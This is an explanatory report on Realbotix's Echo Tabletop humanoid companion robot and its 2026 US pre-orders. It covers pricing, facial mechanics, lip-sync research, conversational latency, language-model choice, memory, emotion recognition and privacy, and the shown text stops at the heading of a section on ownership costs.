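# Realbotix's tabletop humanoid robots and their 2026 US pre-orders

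## What did Realbotix put on sale, and on what terms?

Echo Tabletop is a talking robot in the shape of a human head and torso, without arms or legs. Realbotix, a robot maker in Las Vegas, announced it in late October 2026 and began taking paid reservations in the United States. The robot costs $11,950 and comes as one of four characters, two women and two men. An owner also needs a monthly subscription to talk with it. Realbotix plans to start shipping in the second half of 2027, and as of early December 2026 no customer has received one. The Echo line also includes Echo Full Body, which is as tall as an adult but does not walk, and costs about five times as much.

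Realbotix Corp. is a holding company listed on the TSX Venture Exchange, a Canadian market for young companies. One subsidiary, Realbotix LLC, has about 25 staff and makes the Echo robots. Another, Intima LLC, sells adult products and owns 86% of RealDoll, a long-established sex doll brand. Realbotix said in a 2026 statement on its corporate structure that the two subsidiaries share no employees, products, inventory or technology. Andrew Kiguel, the chief executive, had already told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that "Realbotix robots are not capable of physical intimacy."

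### What kind of machine it is

Realbotix's Echo Tabletop has a face, neck and upper body, which make it a humanoid, a robot with the form of a human body or a recognisable part of one. The New Atlas report that brought it to wide notice, *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (Thompson, 2026), called the four models "essentially armless torsos." Most humanoids in the news walk and handle objects. A typical example is Neo, a walking household robot from the company 1X (Fortune, 2025). Neo is meant for chores, though it did none of its tasks autonomously in a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter, and a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes control of it for complicated jobs. Echo Tabletop is not equipped for chores. Thompson attributes its partial body to price, since a torso can sell for less than walking humanoids are likely to cost consumers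 for some years.

A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gaze and facial expression, rather than to do physical work. Some social robots look human, while others look like animals or toys. Realbotix makes humanoid social robots, so its Echo Tabletop doesn't do the kind of physical work that Neo is built for.

An AI companion is software or a robot designed to sustain a personal relationship with its user. Many are phone apps. A companion differs from an ordinary chatbot mainly in that it keeps a stable character and stores details from earlier conversations, so the user can pick up where the last one ended. In Koetsier's *Robots* (2026), an interview published on 23 November, Kiguel compared the company's AI to a SIM card that an owner moves from one phone to the next, and said that the robot is "just the interface." On that view, the $11,950 pays for a face and a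 body for a companion that could also run on a laptop.

A language model is an AI program, trained on very large amounts of writing, that replies to text with text. Realbotix advertises that Echo works with the three best-known ones, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model supplies the words the robot speaks, so a good part of what an owner hears will depend on the company that makes the model (OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) rather than on Realbotix.

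### The four characters and the basic terms

The characters are Aria, Mila, Dave and Amar, and all four come in both sizes. Realbotix introduced them in a post on X on 26 October, which promised that each has "its own face, voice, and personality." RT en Español's *Lanzan robots hiperrealistas con IA que 'leen' tus emociones (VIDEO)* (2026) reproduces the post in full. RT is a Russian state outlet, and its article is useful here mainly for that post. Each character comes with a moulded face and a starting personality. The owner can later adjust the personality in an app, but no setting changes the face.

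The fullest list of terms in English is in MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026), a summary of Thompson's article on a Montana business-news site.

| | Echo Tabletop | Echo Full Body |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Armless torso | Adult height, does not walk |
| Price at launch | $11,950 | $59,950 |
| Planned first run | 225 units | 25 units |
| Planned shipping | Second half of 2027 | Second half of 2027 |

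If Realbotix sold all 250 robots in this small run at these prices, it would take in about $4.2 million, including roughly $2.7 million from the tabletop model.

Buyers pay a $199 reservation fee, less than 2% of the price of Echo Tabletop, to join the queue. The fee does not cover the subscription, which starts at $19.99 a month. Press accounts describe the $199 differently. MATR calls it a "reservation fee," RT en Español describes a deposit, and Safa's *روبوتات شبيهة بالبشر مصممة للرفقة* (2026), from a Palestinian news agency, describes an advance payment. A deposit or an advance normally counts toward the purchase price, which would leave $11,751 to pay. A separate fee would bring the total to $12,149, more than the "under $12,000" given in headlines. None of the three accounts specifies whether the $199 counts toward the price or whether a buyer who withdraws gets it back.

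Realbotix will deliver the robots only within the United States, according to MATR. Thompson's headline, addressed to Americans, is consistent with this. Readers elsewhere could easily have missed the restriction because much of the early coverage appeared abroad with prices in local currency. For example, the headline of Krawczyk's Polish article, *Zaklepiesz za 780 zł. Humanoidalne roboty marzeń już dostępne* (2026), gives the price of a reservation as 780 złoty. Buyers outside the United States may want to assume the limit applies and confirm it with the company before paying.

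Two of the launch figures have since become less certain. The introduction to Koetsier's interview with Kiguel, four weeks after the launch, gives the price of the full-body version as $49,950, which is $10,000 less than the launch price, and mentions a plan to produce 1,000 robots for delivery in 2027, four times the announced run. The production figures may be compatible, because Safa and RT both describe the 250 units as a first batch. Realbotix could make more in the same year, although it would have to work fast if shipping starts in July or later. As for the price, either Realbotix cut it in November or one of the figures is wrong. More reports give the launch figures, but they all rely on the same announcement and so do not confirm one another. Every account, including Koetsier's, gives the price of Echo Tabletop as $11,950.

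Realbotix was offering robots well before October 2026, although its launch post called Echo its "first commercial robot line." An older Realbotix product page, *AI-Enabled Robots*, lists a B-Series bust, an M-Series robot with a panelled modular body and an F-Series full-bodied robot, all extensively customisable, with options including extra heads and custom voices. Koetsier puts the price of previous models at around $200,000, without saying which models. The Robot Report described that earlier trade as business-to-business, with hotels, casinos and shops as the intended customers. With Echo, Realbotix instead offers a short menu of ready-made characters at published prices, which individuals can reserve online. The word "first" is fair if it means the company's first standardised line.

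### When reservations opened

Reservations were open by 27 October 2026 and very likely opened the day before. Realbotix published its post on 26 October, with the words "The wait is over," and issued a press release through Business Wire titled *Realbotix Launches Echo Humanoid Robot Line*. Safa reported on the afternoon of 27 October, Jerusalem time, that customers could already reserve a unit for $199. It was then early morning in Las Vegas, so unless the company opened reservations overnight, they must have begun with the announcement.

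*ChatGPT dostał ludzką twarz. Za tego robota zapłacisz 237 tys. zł*, another report from those first days, on the Polish technology site GeekWeek, gives the same four names, two prices and split of 225 and 25 units, so the main terms were public from the start. More coverage followed about a week later, and sources that date the pre-orders to November are repeating the date of that coverage. Thompson's article appeared on 4 November, and on the same day Krawczyk wrote that the Echo robots had "just" gone on presale. MATR followed on 5 November and RT on 12 November.

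### What the company intends it for

The launch release gives the purpose as "companionship, education, and wellness." Kiguel also put companionship first, according to MATR's summary, presenting Echo as a response to loneliness that offers company without replacing human connection. Echo takes Realbotix LLC, the subsidiary that makes the robots, into companionship with a product that a private person can put on a table at home. In its 2026 statement on its structure, Realbotix described Realbotix LLC as a commercial and enterprise business working in education, healthcare, hospitality, entertainment, customer service and wellness. Companionship was not on that list but appeared in the description of Intima LLC, which serves "the adult wellness and companionship market."

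RT en Español also lists care of older people and work as a brand ambassador, and both Safa and GeekWeek include therapy among the tabletop model's uses. Therapy implies treating a condition, so it requires a different kind of evidence from wellness, a loose commercial term that can cover anything from relaxation to a pleasant chat.

Kiguel told Koetsier that interest was about equal across several fields, including education, elder care and conferences. He said Realbotix could supply a tutor in any language for $5 a month, and that a lifelike robot at a conference draws a crowd that wants photographs and conversation. He also said families of people with dementia want something that can check whether a parent has taken medication and report to relatives, doctors or nurses. The $5 tutor is a digital twin, a version of the robot's character on a screen, so a student could use it without having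 a robot at home. Checking on medication requires reliable observation, because a mistake could harm someone. A conference robot only has to interest each visitor for a few minutes. Of the three uses, this is the closest to what Realbotix robots have already done in public, but the least like providing daily company to someone who lives alone. Interest from prospective customers doesn't show that they will place orders or that the robot does any of these jobs well.

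That evidence cannot yet exist for Echo in people's homes, because nobody outside the company has lived with one. The press's information about how naturally the robots talk, how quickly they answer and how well they read a face comes from Realbotix, as does the photograph of the line-up in GeekWeek's report. Kiguel cites one robot's two weeks in Times Square and the company's appearances at CES, the annual consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, where its robots talk with visitors from opening to closing. These appearances are somewhat reassuring, since a long day among strangers is harder to stage than a short video. But the robots at past shows were earlier models, and a buyer can learn little from a few minutes at a booth about living with one for months.

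Realbotix says it will exhibit the Echo line at CES 2027 in January, where visitors can compare the robots with the company's descriptions months before the first deliveries. MATR puts "order fulfillment" early in 2027 and shipping in the second half of the year, but doesn't explain how an order could be fulfilled before anything ships. This most likely means that Realbotix will ask people who have paid the $199 reservation fee to place full orders soon after the show. If so, some buyers will have to decide whether to spend nearly $12,000 at least several months before they receive a robot.

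## What can the robot's body do, and what can it not do?

Echo Tabletop can move its face and speak, but it has no hands and cannot leave the table. It is about 81 cm tall and weighs 11.3 kg, according to the launch specifications in GeekWeek, so most adults could carry it. Silicone skin covers the face and neck, and the voice comes from built-in speakers. All of these details come from the maker. Realbotix has since renamed the Echo line Realbotix Series 1 without changing the robot, so buyers may see either name.

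### Size and moving parts

Engineers describe how freely a robot can move by counting its degrees of freedom, the independent directions in which its parts can move. An eyeball that only turns left and right has one, and an eyeball that also turns up and down has two. Echo Tabletop has 17 degrees of freedom. Echo Full Body has 39, which GeekWeek says allows more elaborate movement of the upper body.

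The company's older B-Series bust makes a useful comparison. Its specifications appear on a retailer's page, RobotShop's *Realbotix B-Series Robotic AI Enabled Bust*.

| | Echo Tabletop | Echo Full Body | B-Series bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | About 81 cm | 183 or 196 cm, depending on the version | 61 cm with base |
| Weight | 11.3 kg | About 40 kg | About 11.3 kg with base |
| Degrees of freedom | 17 | 39 | 17 |

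The bust and Echo Tabletop weigh the same and have the same number of degrees of freedom, so Echo Tabletop may be largely the B-Series mechanism in a taller torso. That would be mildly good news for buyers, since Realbotix would be making something it has made before.

The introduction to Koetsier's interview with Kiguel credits the robots' expressions to "just 18 servos," one more than the 17 degrees of freedom. A servo is a small motor that turns to a commanded position and holds it. The simplest arrangement is one servo for each degree of freedom, and RobotShop lists the B-Series that way, with 17 motors. A robot with 18 servos could still have 17 degrees of freedom if two of them share one heavy movement, such as nodding the head. One of the figures may also be slightly wrong, though an owner would be unlikely to notice the difference.

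Echo Tabletop's total of 17 is low compared with recent research robots' faces. *Morpheus* (2025) describes a face with 33 actuators (motors and other devices that produce movement), and *ROSE* (2026) describes a compact one with 34. The robot head in *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* (2026) has 29 degrees of freedom, 14 of them around the mouth. If Echo Tabletop used 14 for its mouth, it would have only three left for the eyes, eyelids, brows, cheeks and neck, so its mouth almost certainly makes fewer shapes than that head's. More motors don't guarantee a better face, though, because software has to coordinate them all and each one is another part that can break.

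### How motors move a soft face

*Morphology-Independent Facial Expression Imitation for Human-Face Robots* (2026) notes that most robots with human faces are proprietary designs. Realbotix's robots are also proprietary. The company holds three patents in this area, including one on an interchangeable face, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Realbotix makes transition from novelty to embodied AI*. Kiguel told Mitchell that the face comes off so that technicians can reach a fault without cutting the skin.

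*Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how such a face works, based on one built and tested at Columbia University. Like Echo's face, it uses motors to move a soft silicone skin, but it is not Realbotix's design, and Echo's parts may differ.

A rod or cable connects each servo to a point on the skin's inner surface. When the servo turns, that point moves, and the silicone around it stretches or folds much as real skin does when a muscle contracts. Cables can only pull, but the Columbia robot's rigid linkages can also push, so its lips can pout as well as draw back. Magnets hold the skin to the mechanism, so the skin is easy to replace.

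A robot of this kind smiles by using separate servos to draw the corners of its mouth outwards and up and to raise its cheeks. To blink, it uses a servo to swing the eyelid down over the eyeball and back. It shifts its gaze by swivelling both eyeballs together, and turns its neck as well for a larger movement. Earlier Realbotix robots have the parts for all of these movements. *Realbotix*, a CES 2026 report by the German technology site heise online, lists separately controlled actuators for the mouth, eyelids, eyebrows and cheeks, as well as servos that move the head and sense its position. Optional cameras in the eyes help the robot follow a person.

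### Why lips are hard to synchronise

Speech demands more of the face than a smile does, because the mouth has to change shape many times a second and in time with the sound. The Columbia robot has ten degrees of freedom for this: four at the corners of the mouth, three in the upper lip, two in the lower lip and one in the jaw. Hu and colleagues had it learn to use them rather than programming a movement for each sound:

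1. The robot made random mouth movements in front of a camera, which recorded about 20,000 frames along with the motor commands that produced them.
2. A speech program turned written text into audio.
3. A video program generated a clip of the same robot face apparently speaking that audio. This clip was the target.
4. A neural network worked out the motor commands that would bring the real mouth closest to each frame of the target. It also took account of the preceding commands, so that the lips moved smoothly.

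A robot's mouth can't change shape instantly, as an on-screen character's can, because its motors need time to start and stop and its elastic skin pulls back against them. The sounds p, b and m are especially difficult because the lips have to close completely, and "papa" requires this twice in quick succession. People also begin shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound comes out, so a robot that waits for the sound starts too late. If a robot composes its replies as text, its software has the next word before the voice speaks it and could in principle start moving the lips early.

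Hu and colleagues measured how far the robot's mouth was from the target, using their own network to compare the images. They also asked 1,300 people to watch three videos of the robot, each made with a different method, and pick the one closest to the target.

| Method | Error on the first test sentence (lower is better) | Share of viewers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned method | 0.014 | 62% |
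| Lips 0.033 seconds out of step | 0.049 | Not in the viewer test |
| Lips 0.5 seconds out of step | 0.361 | Not in the viewer test |
| Closest match by lip outline | 0.401 | 14% |
| Random mouth movements | 0.537 | Not in the viewer test |
| Jaw opens wider for louder sound | 0.627 | 23% |

A mismatch of 0.033 seconds, about one frame of ordinary video, more than tripled the error. Moving only the jaw, which Hu and colleagues describe as the traditional approach in many face robots, scored worse than moving the mouth at random. Yet viewers preferred the jaw method to matching by lip outline, even though that had a lower error. The error figure is evidently an imperfect guide to what people notice, and the viewer test is better evidence. But viewers only picked the best of three, without rating whether it looked natural, and the researchers call the system "far from perfect."

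Realbotix has depended on an outside service for lip synchronisation. According to an FAQ on an older Realbotix product page, its robots conversed only in English because Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, could not synchronise lips in other languages. The company advertises more than 100 languages for Echo. Either the service has improved, Realbotix has found another method, or Echo's lips will match some languages better than others. Good synchronisation across languages is feasible, since the Columbia robot spoke ten languages that were not in its training data, with errors in the same range as for English.

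### The choice not to walk

Kiguel told Koetsier that Realbotix left out walking because two-legged robots typically run for only 30 to 60 minutes on a battery and are "not safe to be around humans."

Kiguel's battery claim is too sweeping. Neo, 1X's walking robot, lasts four hours on a charge, according to a photo caption in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). That figure probably comes from 1X, but it is at least four times Kiguel's. New Atlas adds that Neo can find its wall-mounted charger, walk to it and plug itself in. Kiguel is still right that a stationary robot has the advantage, because it can stay plugged in and talk all day.

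Safety is harder to judge. Neo weighs 66 lb (30 kg) and has a soft body under a fabric cover, and New Atlas described it as looking "mostly harmless." It should hurt less in a collision than a heavier, harder robot, but this is inferred from its design rather than from tests, and a 30 kg machine as tall as a person can still fall on someone. A robot without legs avoids that risk. Kiguel offered no injury figures to support a judgement on walking robots in general.

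Thompson's reason, price, is probably the stronger one. Kiguel also told Koetsier that Realbotix is a small company that isn't trying to compete with the large companies that make walking robots. Legs would also add little to a robot meant for conversation.

Even Echo Full Body will probably stay where someone puts it. The earlier full-body model had a wheeled base that a person steered by remote control, but according to Koetsier's summary, Realbotix is "abandoning motorized mobility for now." He also calls the new platform wheeled, which may only mean that an owner can push it.

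Echo Tabletop may not have a battery. Kiguel mentioned a 10-hour battery and the option of running from a wall socket, but he was talking about the company's robots in general. The full-body Aria that Realbotix showed at CES 2026 runs for four to eight hours, according to Mitchell, while RobotShop lists the B-Series bust as "plug-in only." If Echo Tabletop is also plug-in only, owners will have to switch it off before moving it to another room.

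### What visitors saw of earlier robots

At CES in January 2026 the company showed three full-body robots, Aria, Melody and David. heise online talked with Melody and found that the robots' lips and jaws moved along with their speech. The hall was so noisy that visitors could talk with the robots only through handheld microphones. The demonstrations therefore didn't show how well Echo will hear its owner in ordinary conversation across a table in a living room, which is much quieter.

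Reports from that show were largely favourable about the robots' looks. Mitchell, a robotics investor, noted the "lifelike skin," and *CES 2026*, a post on the product blog Gadget Flow, described subtle facial movements and eye contact that "felt almost social." Realbotix reported that two of its robots held an unscripted conversation with each other for more than two hours. That shows some endurance, but it reveals little about how either robot would cope with a person who interrupts or changes the subject.

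Reactions had been cooler a year earlier. Tangermann, in *Robotic Companion*, saw an "unsettlingly dazed expression" in Aria's eyes at CES 2025, and quoted a CNET reporter who found the robot "a weird blend of attentive and mildly inebriated." heise online notes that the company had only early prototypes to show that year, so the hardware may well have improved since then. Tangermann was also sceptical of the whole product and suspected it had a sexual purpose, whereas a gadget blog has every reason to be enthusiastic.

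### The uncanny valley

A dazed look bothers people more on a human face than on a toy's. The usual explanation is the uncanny valley, a hypothesis that Reuters' *Columbia engineers teach robot to lip-sync by watching itself and humans* (2026) traces to a 1970s paper by Masahiro Mori, a Japanese robotics professor. Under this hypothesis, people warm to robots as they become more human-like, but grow uneasy when a robot looks almost human and something is slightly off. The warmth returns only when the likeness is nearly perfect. The "valley" is the dip on a graph of how much people like a robot against how human it looks.

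The evidence for the dip is weaker than its fame suggests. A 2022 review by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, which Hu and colleagues cite, pooled earlier experiments and found that people liked robots more as human likeness rose from low to moderate. Too few of the experiments used highly lifelike robots to show whether liking then falls, but engineers often treat the effect as established. Hu and colleagues warn that a humanoid with poor lip movement will seem lifeless, and *ROSE* opens with a similar point, that a still or badly timed face can make a conversation feel distant. Both are plausible reasons to build a better face, but the Columbia viewers judged only how well the lips matched, not whether the robot made them uneasy.

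Even if there is no general uncanny valley, a very lifelike face creates a practical problem for Realbotix, because realistic skin leads people to expect realistic movement and they have a lifetime's practice at reading faces. They would not expect a cartoon robot's lips to close on a "p". With 17 degrees of freedom, Echo Tabletop may well look most human when it is still, which is also how buyers see it in photographs. Over time, some owners may stop noticing the flaws, while others may find them harder to ignore. Visitors to CES 2027 could check the lip movement by asking the robot to say "papa" or "maybe" and watching from close up whether its lips shut in time with the sound.

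## How does it converse, see and remember?

Echo Tabletop converses through a chain of programs, most of which probably run outside the robot. One program turns the owner's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, another program reads the reply aloud, and motors move the lips to match. Realbotix has described parts of this chain, mainly for its earlier robots. The rest is inference from how similar systems usually work.

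### One question, from microphone to lips

Echo Tabletop may not have a built-in microphone. In an FAQ for its earlier models, Realbotix wrote that they had none and relied on the device controlling the robot, such as a phone or laptop, to pick up speech. The company was working on a new microphone system at the time. If Echo Tabletop also lacks a microphone, its owner will have to keep the controlling device within earshot.

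| Step | What Realbotix has disclosed | What probably happens |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Earlier robots relied on the owner's phone, tablet or computer | Echo does the same or has a new built-in microphone |
| Speech recognition | Echo handles more than 100 languages | An online service turns the sound into text |
| Language model | Echo works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | The app sends the question along with a description of Mila and any relevant memories |
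| Speech synthesis | Each character has its own voice | An online service produces the audio a sentence at a time |
| Lip movement | On earlier robots, a web app controlled the lips, with help from Azure | The app turns a timed list of mouth shapes into servo positions |

Azure can supply a spoken sentence together with a timed list of visemes, the mouth shapes that go with its sounds. Realbotix relied on Azure for lip synchronisation, which suggests that its robots used such a list. Their web app, which Realbotix calls the robot's "central nervous system" in its FAQ, sent commands to the motors over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. If the Robot Configuration App does the same job for Echo, Echo itself is mostly a speaker and a set of motors.

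### Where the delay comes from

People answer one another quickly. In *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* (2009), Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds. Machines are usually slower. In *Full-Duplex-Bench* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, took about 1.3 seconds on average to start speaking after a person finished. Moshi, a model that processes sound without first turning it into text, took less than 0.3 seconds, but its replies to interruptions were much less relevant. Newer systems may well improve on both speed and relevance.

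A worked example shows how the time adds up in a chain like Echo's. The figures are round assumptions, not measurements of the robot.

| Stage | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure the owner has finished | 0.5 seconds |
| Completing the transcript | 0.1 seconds |
| Language model starts its reply | 0.4 seconds |
| Language model finishes a first sentence of eight words | 0.2 seconds |
| Voice program produces its first sound | 0.2 seconds |
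| Signals travel over the internet and to the motors | 0.1 seconds |
| Total | 1.5 seconds |

This assumes that the voice starts speaking the first sentence while the model is still writing the second. At the same 40 words a second, the model takes 1.5 seconds to write a 60-word reply. If the system waited for the full reply before speaking, the owner would hear nothing for 2.8 seconds. A model set to reason at length before answering could take much longer.

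The half-second wait at the start is the largest part of the delay, and a faster language model would not remove it. A shorter wait would make the robot interrupt people who pause mid-sentence. An older person searching for a word may need a wait of several seconds, which would annoy a quick talker. Anyone buying the robot for a parent may want to ask whether they can adjust the wait.

A pause before an answer is more awkward when the robot has a lifelike face, since a person who stared for two seconds before every answer would seem odd. Realbotix could use the face to fill the pause by having the robot glance aside or raise its eyebrows. The FAQ lists a "thinking" gesture for the larger robots but only speaking animations for the bust, the model that Echo Tabletop most resembles.

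Koetsier asked Kiguel how the robots converse in real time when a question may have to go to ChatGPT and back. Kiguel first pointed to their public appearances, where a visitor tolerates any delay for only a few minutes.

### ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini

The choice of language model probably affects an owner's conversations more than any other setting. It determines how many topics the robot can discuss, how well it follows a rambling story and which requests it refuses. Realbotix supplies the character, most likely as written instructions sent to the model with every question. The instructions might be that Mila is cheerful and should keep her answers short. Models follow such instructions differently, so Mila may seem like a slightly different person if the owner switches from Claude to Gemini, even with the same face and voice.

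A character can also change without the owner doing anything, because AI companies regularly replace their models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The first Echo owners will probably start with models that aren't out yet, and those will change again while they own the robot.

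Earlier Realbotix robots could also run on the company's own models, which it had adapted from base models it declined to name. Owners could instead connect a model running on a nearby computer, through a program such as LM Studio. The launch publicity for Echo focuses on the three famous names, but Koetsier's introduction lists how local models affect conversation speed as one of the interview's topics, so Realbotix may keep that option. It would suit a technically confident owner with a powerful computer, who would gain more control but probably have to use a less capable model.

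All of these models sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements that sound convincing. Realbotix says in its FAQ that it cannot eliminate the problem and that human oversight is "critical" for catching it. A hotel can have an employee check what its robot tells guests, but someone who lives alone with an Echo has nobody to do this, which is a good reason not to rely on it for advice about medicines.

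### Languages and the internet connection

Realbotix's language claims have grown quickly. An older company page offered only English, but in July 2025 Robotics & Automation News reported that the company's robot Aria could converse in 15 core languages and more than 147 dialects, with cloud support. Realbotix claims more than 100 languages for Echo, and GeekWeek adds that the robot is meant to answer in whichever language a person uses.

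"More than 100" could count only languages, or it could include regional varieties, as the figure of 147 did. The difference matters much more to someone who speaks a less common language than to a Spanish speaker. Every program in the chain has to support the language. The language model is unlikely to be the problem, since the leading models write in many languages, but speech recognition may struggle with a regional accent, or the character's voice may sound foreign. Buyers who want a language other than English would do well to try a long conversation in it before paying the full price.

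An Echo that uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini cannot compose replies without an internet connection, because those models run in their makers' data centres. According to the FAQ for the earlier robots, all of them "require internet connectivity to engage with." Their control app was also online, so even an owner who ran a language model at home needed a connection. During an outage, Echo might still move its face or follow a person with its eyes if that software runs inside the robot. A family that wanted it to remind a parent about medication would need a backup reminder that works offline.

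### Memory and the SIM card

In Kiguel's SIM card design, the companion's AI, including its memory, stays outside the robot. He told Koetsier that this AI learns a person's likes and dislikes and has long-term and short-term memory, "just like a human does."

The resemblance to human memory is loose. A language model normally retains nothing between requests, so the software around it has to send the relevant history each time. Short-term memory is usually the recent conversation, which the software includes in full, while long-term memory is usually a collection of saved notes. Before Mila can name the film, the software has to find a note such as "wants to see the new Almodóvar" and add it to the request.

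Realbotix has not explained its method in that detail, but another maker of a companion robot has. AgriTechTomorrow's *How We Gave Fawn Memory* (2025) describes a system that replies at once, using memories it has already loaded. While the conversation continues, a language model writes search queries based on the latest exchange. The system then ranks the notes it finds and has them ready for the user's next message. This avoids a pause, but a note can arrive one turn too late. With this design, Mila might fail to name the film when first asked and get it right a moment later.

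The robot may also repeat errors in the notes for months, such as calling the owner's sister Anna when her name is Hannah. The earlier Realbotix app let owners view, edit and organise the robot's memories, and set a limit on how much each user could store. Echo owners will want the same editing tools, especially if the software saves what guests say as facts about the owner.

The digital twin is an on-screen version of the companion that shares this memory. Kiguel told Koetsier that every robot comes with one, and GeekWeek reports that Realbotix plans to introduce the Echo twins in 2027 for computers, tablets and phones. An owner could start talking about a film at home and continue on the bus. The owner could also talk to the twin while the robot was away for repair, which may be its most useful function.

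The companion is less portable than a SIM card, which works in phones from many makers, because it depends on Realbotix's software and a current subscription. An owner can move Mila from a robot to a laptop, but probably not to another company's robot.

### What Vinci adds

Vinci, the company's vision system, uses cameras in the robot's eyes. According to GeekWeek, its advertised functions on Echo are face recognition, gaze tracking, detection of emotional signals and spatial awareness, and it processes images locally. Realbotix announced Vinci in April 2026, when it delivered the first robot with the system to the telecommunications company Ericsson. According to the announcement, Vinci can also identify objects and colours and link a returning visitor to earlier conversations. The announcement includes no accuracy figures for any of these functions.

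Face recognition usually works by converting a picture of a face into a list of numbers and comparing it with saved lists. If two lists are close enough, the software treats the faces as the same person's. It can then load the memories saved for that person, so that Mila greets the owner by name and doesn't discuss the owner's film plans with a visitor. Eye contact is simpler. The software finds a face in the camera image, and the servos turn the eyes until the face is in the centre.

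Local processing would be a change from the company's previous vision system. In a February release, Realbotix (2025) said that owners of that system uploaded face data through the control app and that an online AI service analysed the scene in front of the robot. The Robot Report's *Realbotix releases Robotic AI Vision System for its humanoids* (2025) also describes the scene analysis as cloud-based. Recognising a few familiar faces takes little computing power, so Echo could plausibly do it on its own. Describing a whole room is harder, and Realbotix may still send pictures to an outside model for that.

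It is also unclear whether the price of Echo Tabletop includes Vinci. Standard models came without vision, and Realbotix's FAQ put the cost of adding the previous system at about $25,000, more than twice the price of the whole tabletop robot. GeekWeek calls Vinci an "additional" system, which could mean an extra feature or an optional purchase. But RT en Español quotes the company's website as promising that each unit recognises its owner's face. The cost of cameras and vision software may have fallen, but a buyer should get the answer in writing before paying the balance.

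### Reading feelings from a face

In the same sentence, as RT quotes it in Spanish, the website promises that each robot perceives how its owner feels. This is a much stronger claim than GeekWeek's "emotional signals." A camera can detect a smile or a frown, but software has to guess what the person feels, and research gives little support for inferring feelings from facial expressions alone.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed this research and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not reliably. Adults scowled when angry only about 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, so a scowl is weak evidence of anger.

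A later analysis, *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), supports the same conclusion. It pooled studies of six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. On a scale where 1 would mean that an emotion and its expected expression always occur together, the average was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were also counted.

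Software that is good at naming expressions actors pose for photographs can still do badly in a living room, where people hide their feelings or don't show them. Some of the people Realbotix hopes to serve have expressions that are especially hard to read. Parkinson's disease, for instance, often reduces facial movement, so someone with it may look sad or indifferent when they aren't.

Echo can use an owner's words, which are better evidence of how they feel than their face. If an owner tells Mila about a terrible day, a language model can respond to that without a camera. Combining words, tone of voice and expression should improve the robot's guess about their mood, though how much would depend on the system. An occasional wrong guess does little harm in light conversation, since the owner can correct it. It would be more serious if the robot told relatives that a parent seemed content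 and they visited less often as a result.

Realbotix told corporate clients that Vinci's business version collects data on who is interacting with a robot, what they do, how they feel and how engaged they are over time. An unreliable guess about a feeling becomes a bigger problem when software stores it as a fact about a named person. In another release, from 1 April, Realbotix (2026) presents the ability to "track engagement" as a benefit for both retail and commercial users. Echo owners may want to ask whether their robots will keep such records and who can read them.

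### Where the data goes

According to GeekWeek, Realbotix promises that saved memories, conversation history and face recognition data will stay on the robot or a paired phone. This promise concerns where the company stores data, but the robot's software must still send data elsewhere for any conversation that uses an outside language model.

The owner's phone can store the note about Almodóvar, and Realbotix may never see it. But for ChatGPT to answer the question about the film, the software has to send OpenAI both the question and the note. If the owner chooses Claude or Gemini, the text goes to Anthropic or Google instead. Recordings of the owner's voice may also go to a speech recognition company, and the finished reply to a company that turns it into sound. Over months of daily talk, much of what the phone stores could reach these companies. Their terms govern how long they keep it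 and whether they may use it to train new models.

Face data could more easily stay at home if Vinci really does its recognition locally. Digital twins also complicate the promise, because a twin on a laptop needs the memories too if it is to continue yesterday's conversation. The phone could send them directly over home Wi-Fi, but most apps synchronise devices through a company's servers.

Realbotix gave inconsistent answers about where its earlier robots stored data. It says in one part of its FAQ that memory is "stored locally within the cloud," a contradiction because cloud storage is on somebody else's computers. In another part, it says that owners can have their conversations stored locally and that nobody at Realbotix will have access without permission. According to the FAQ, the direct link between app and robot relied on the encryption built into Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, without TLS,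 the extra layer that protects most websites. On a home network with a shared password, that could make it easier for another user to interfere with the robot. Echo may have better protection.

RealDoll, the sex doll brand, makes a similar promise about its own robots. Its president, Sue Ennis, said in *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (Fullerton, 2026) that the company keeps everything on the user's device and does not read conversations. She then said that the company would be able to read a count of physical interactions. Her statement doesn't apply to Echo, which comes from a separate subsidiary, but it shows that a general assurance about local storage can have exceptions for usage data.

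A privacy policy should spell out such exceptions. Embodied's *Privacy policy* for Moxie, a talking robot for children, says the company processes and stores data locally "where possible" and encrypts any data it has to send to the cloud. That wording is less comforting than Realbotix's promise but probably closer to how such robots work. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, a review for shoppers, still raised concerns about what OpenAI and other outside companies would do with the data, and noted that Moxie could record anyone within range, including relatives and guests.

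Guests and children may reveal a lot of personal information without realising it. In *Testing Reachy Mini*, Geerling describes letting his children talk to a small desktop robot connected to OpenAI. Within seconds his daughter had told it her name, and within a couple of minutes she was naming her siblings and pointing them out so it could aim its camera at them. Geerling stopped the app. Echo's human face and friendly questions could well lead people to reveal even more.

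The privacy policy to read for Echo is the one that covers the Robot Configuration App. It should list the companies that receive speech, text and images, how long each one keeps them, and how owners can delete a memory everywhere, including copies held by a digital twin. Privacy law may give owners some of these rights, depending on where they live. Owners who want the strongest protection should ask whether Echo can still use a language model on their own computer, and whether speech recognition and the voice can run there too. If only the language model runs at home, recordings of everything they say to the robot may still leave the house.

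## What does it cost to own, and how does that compare?

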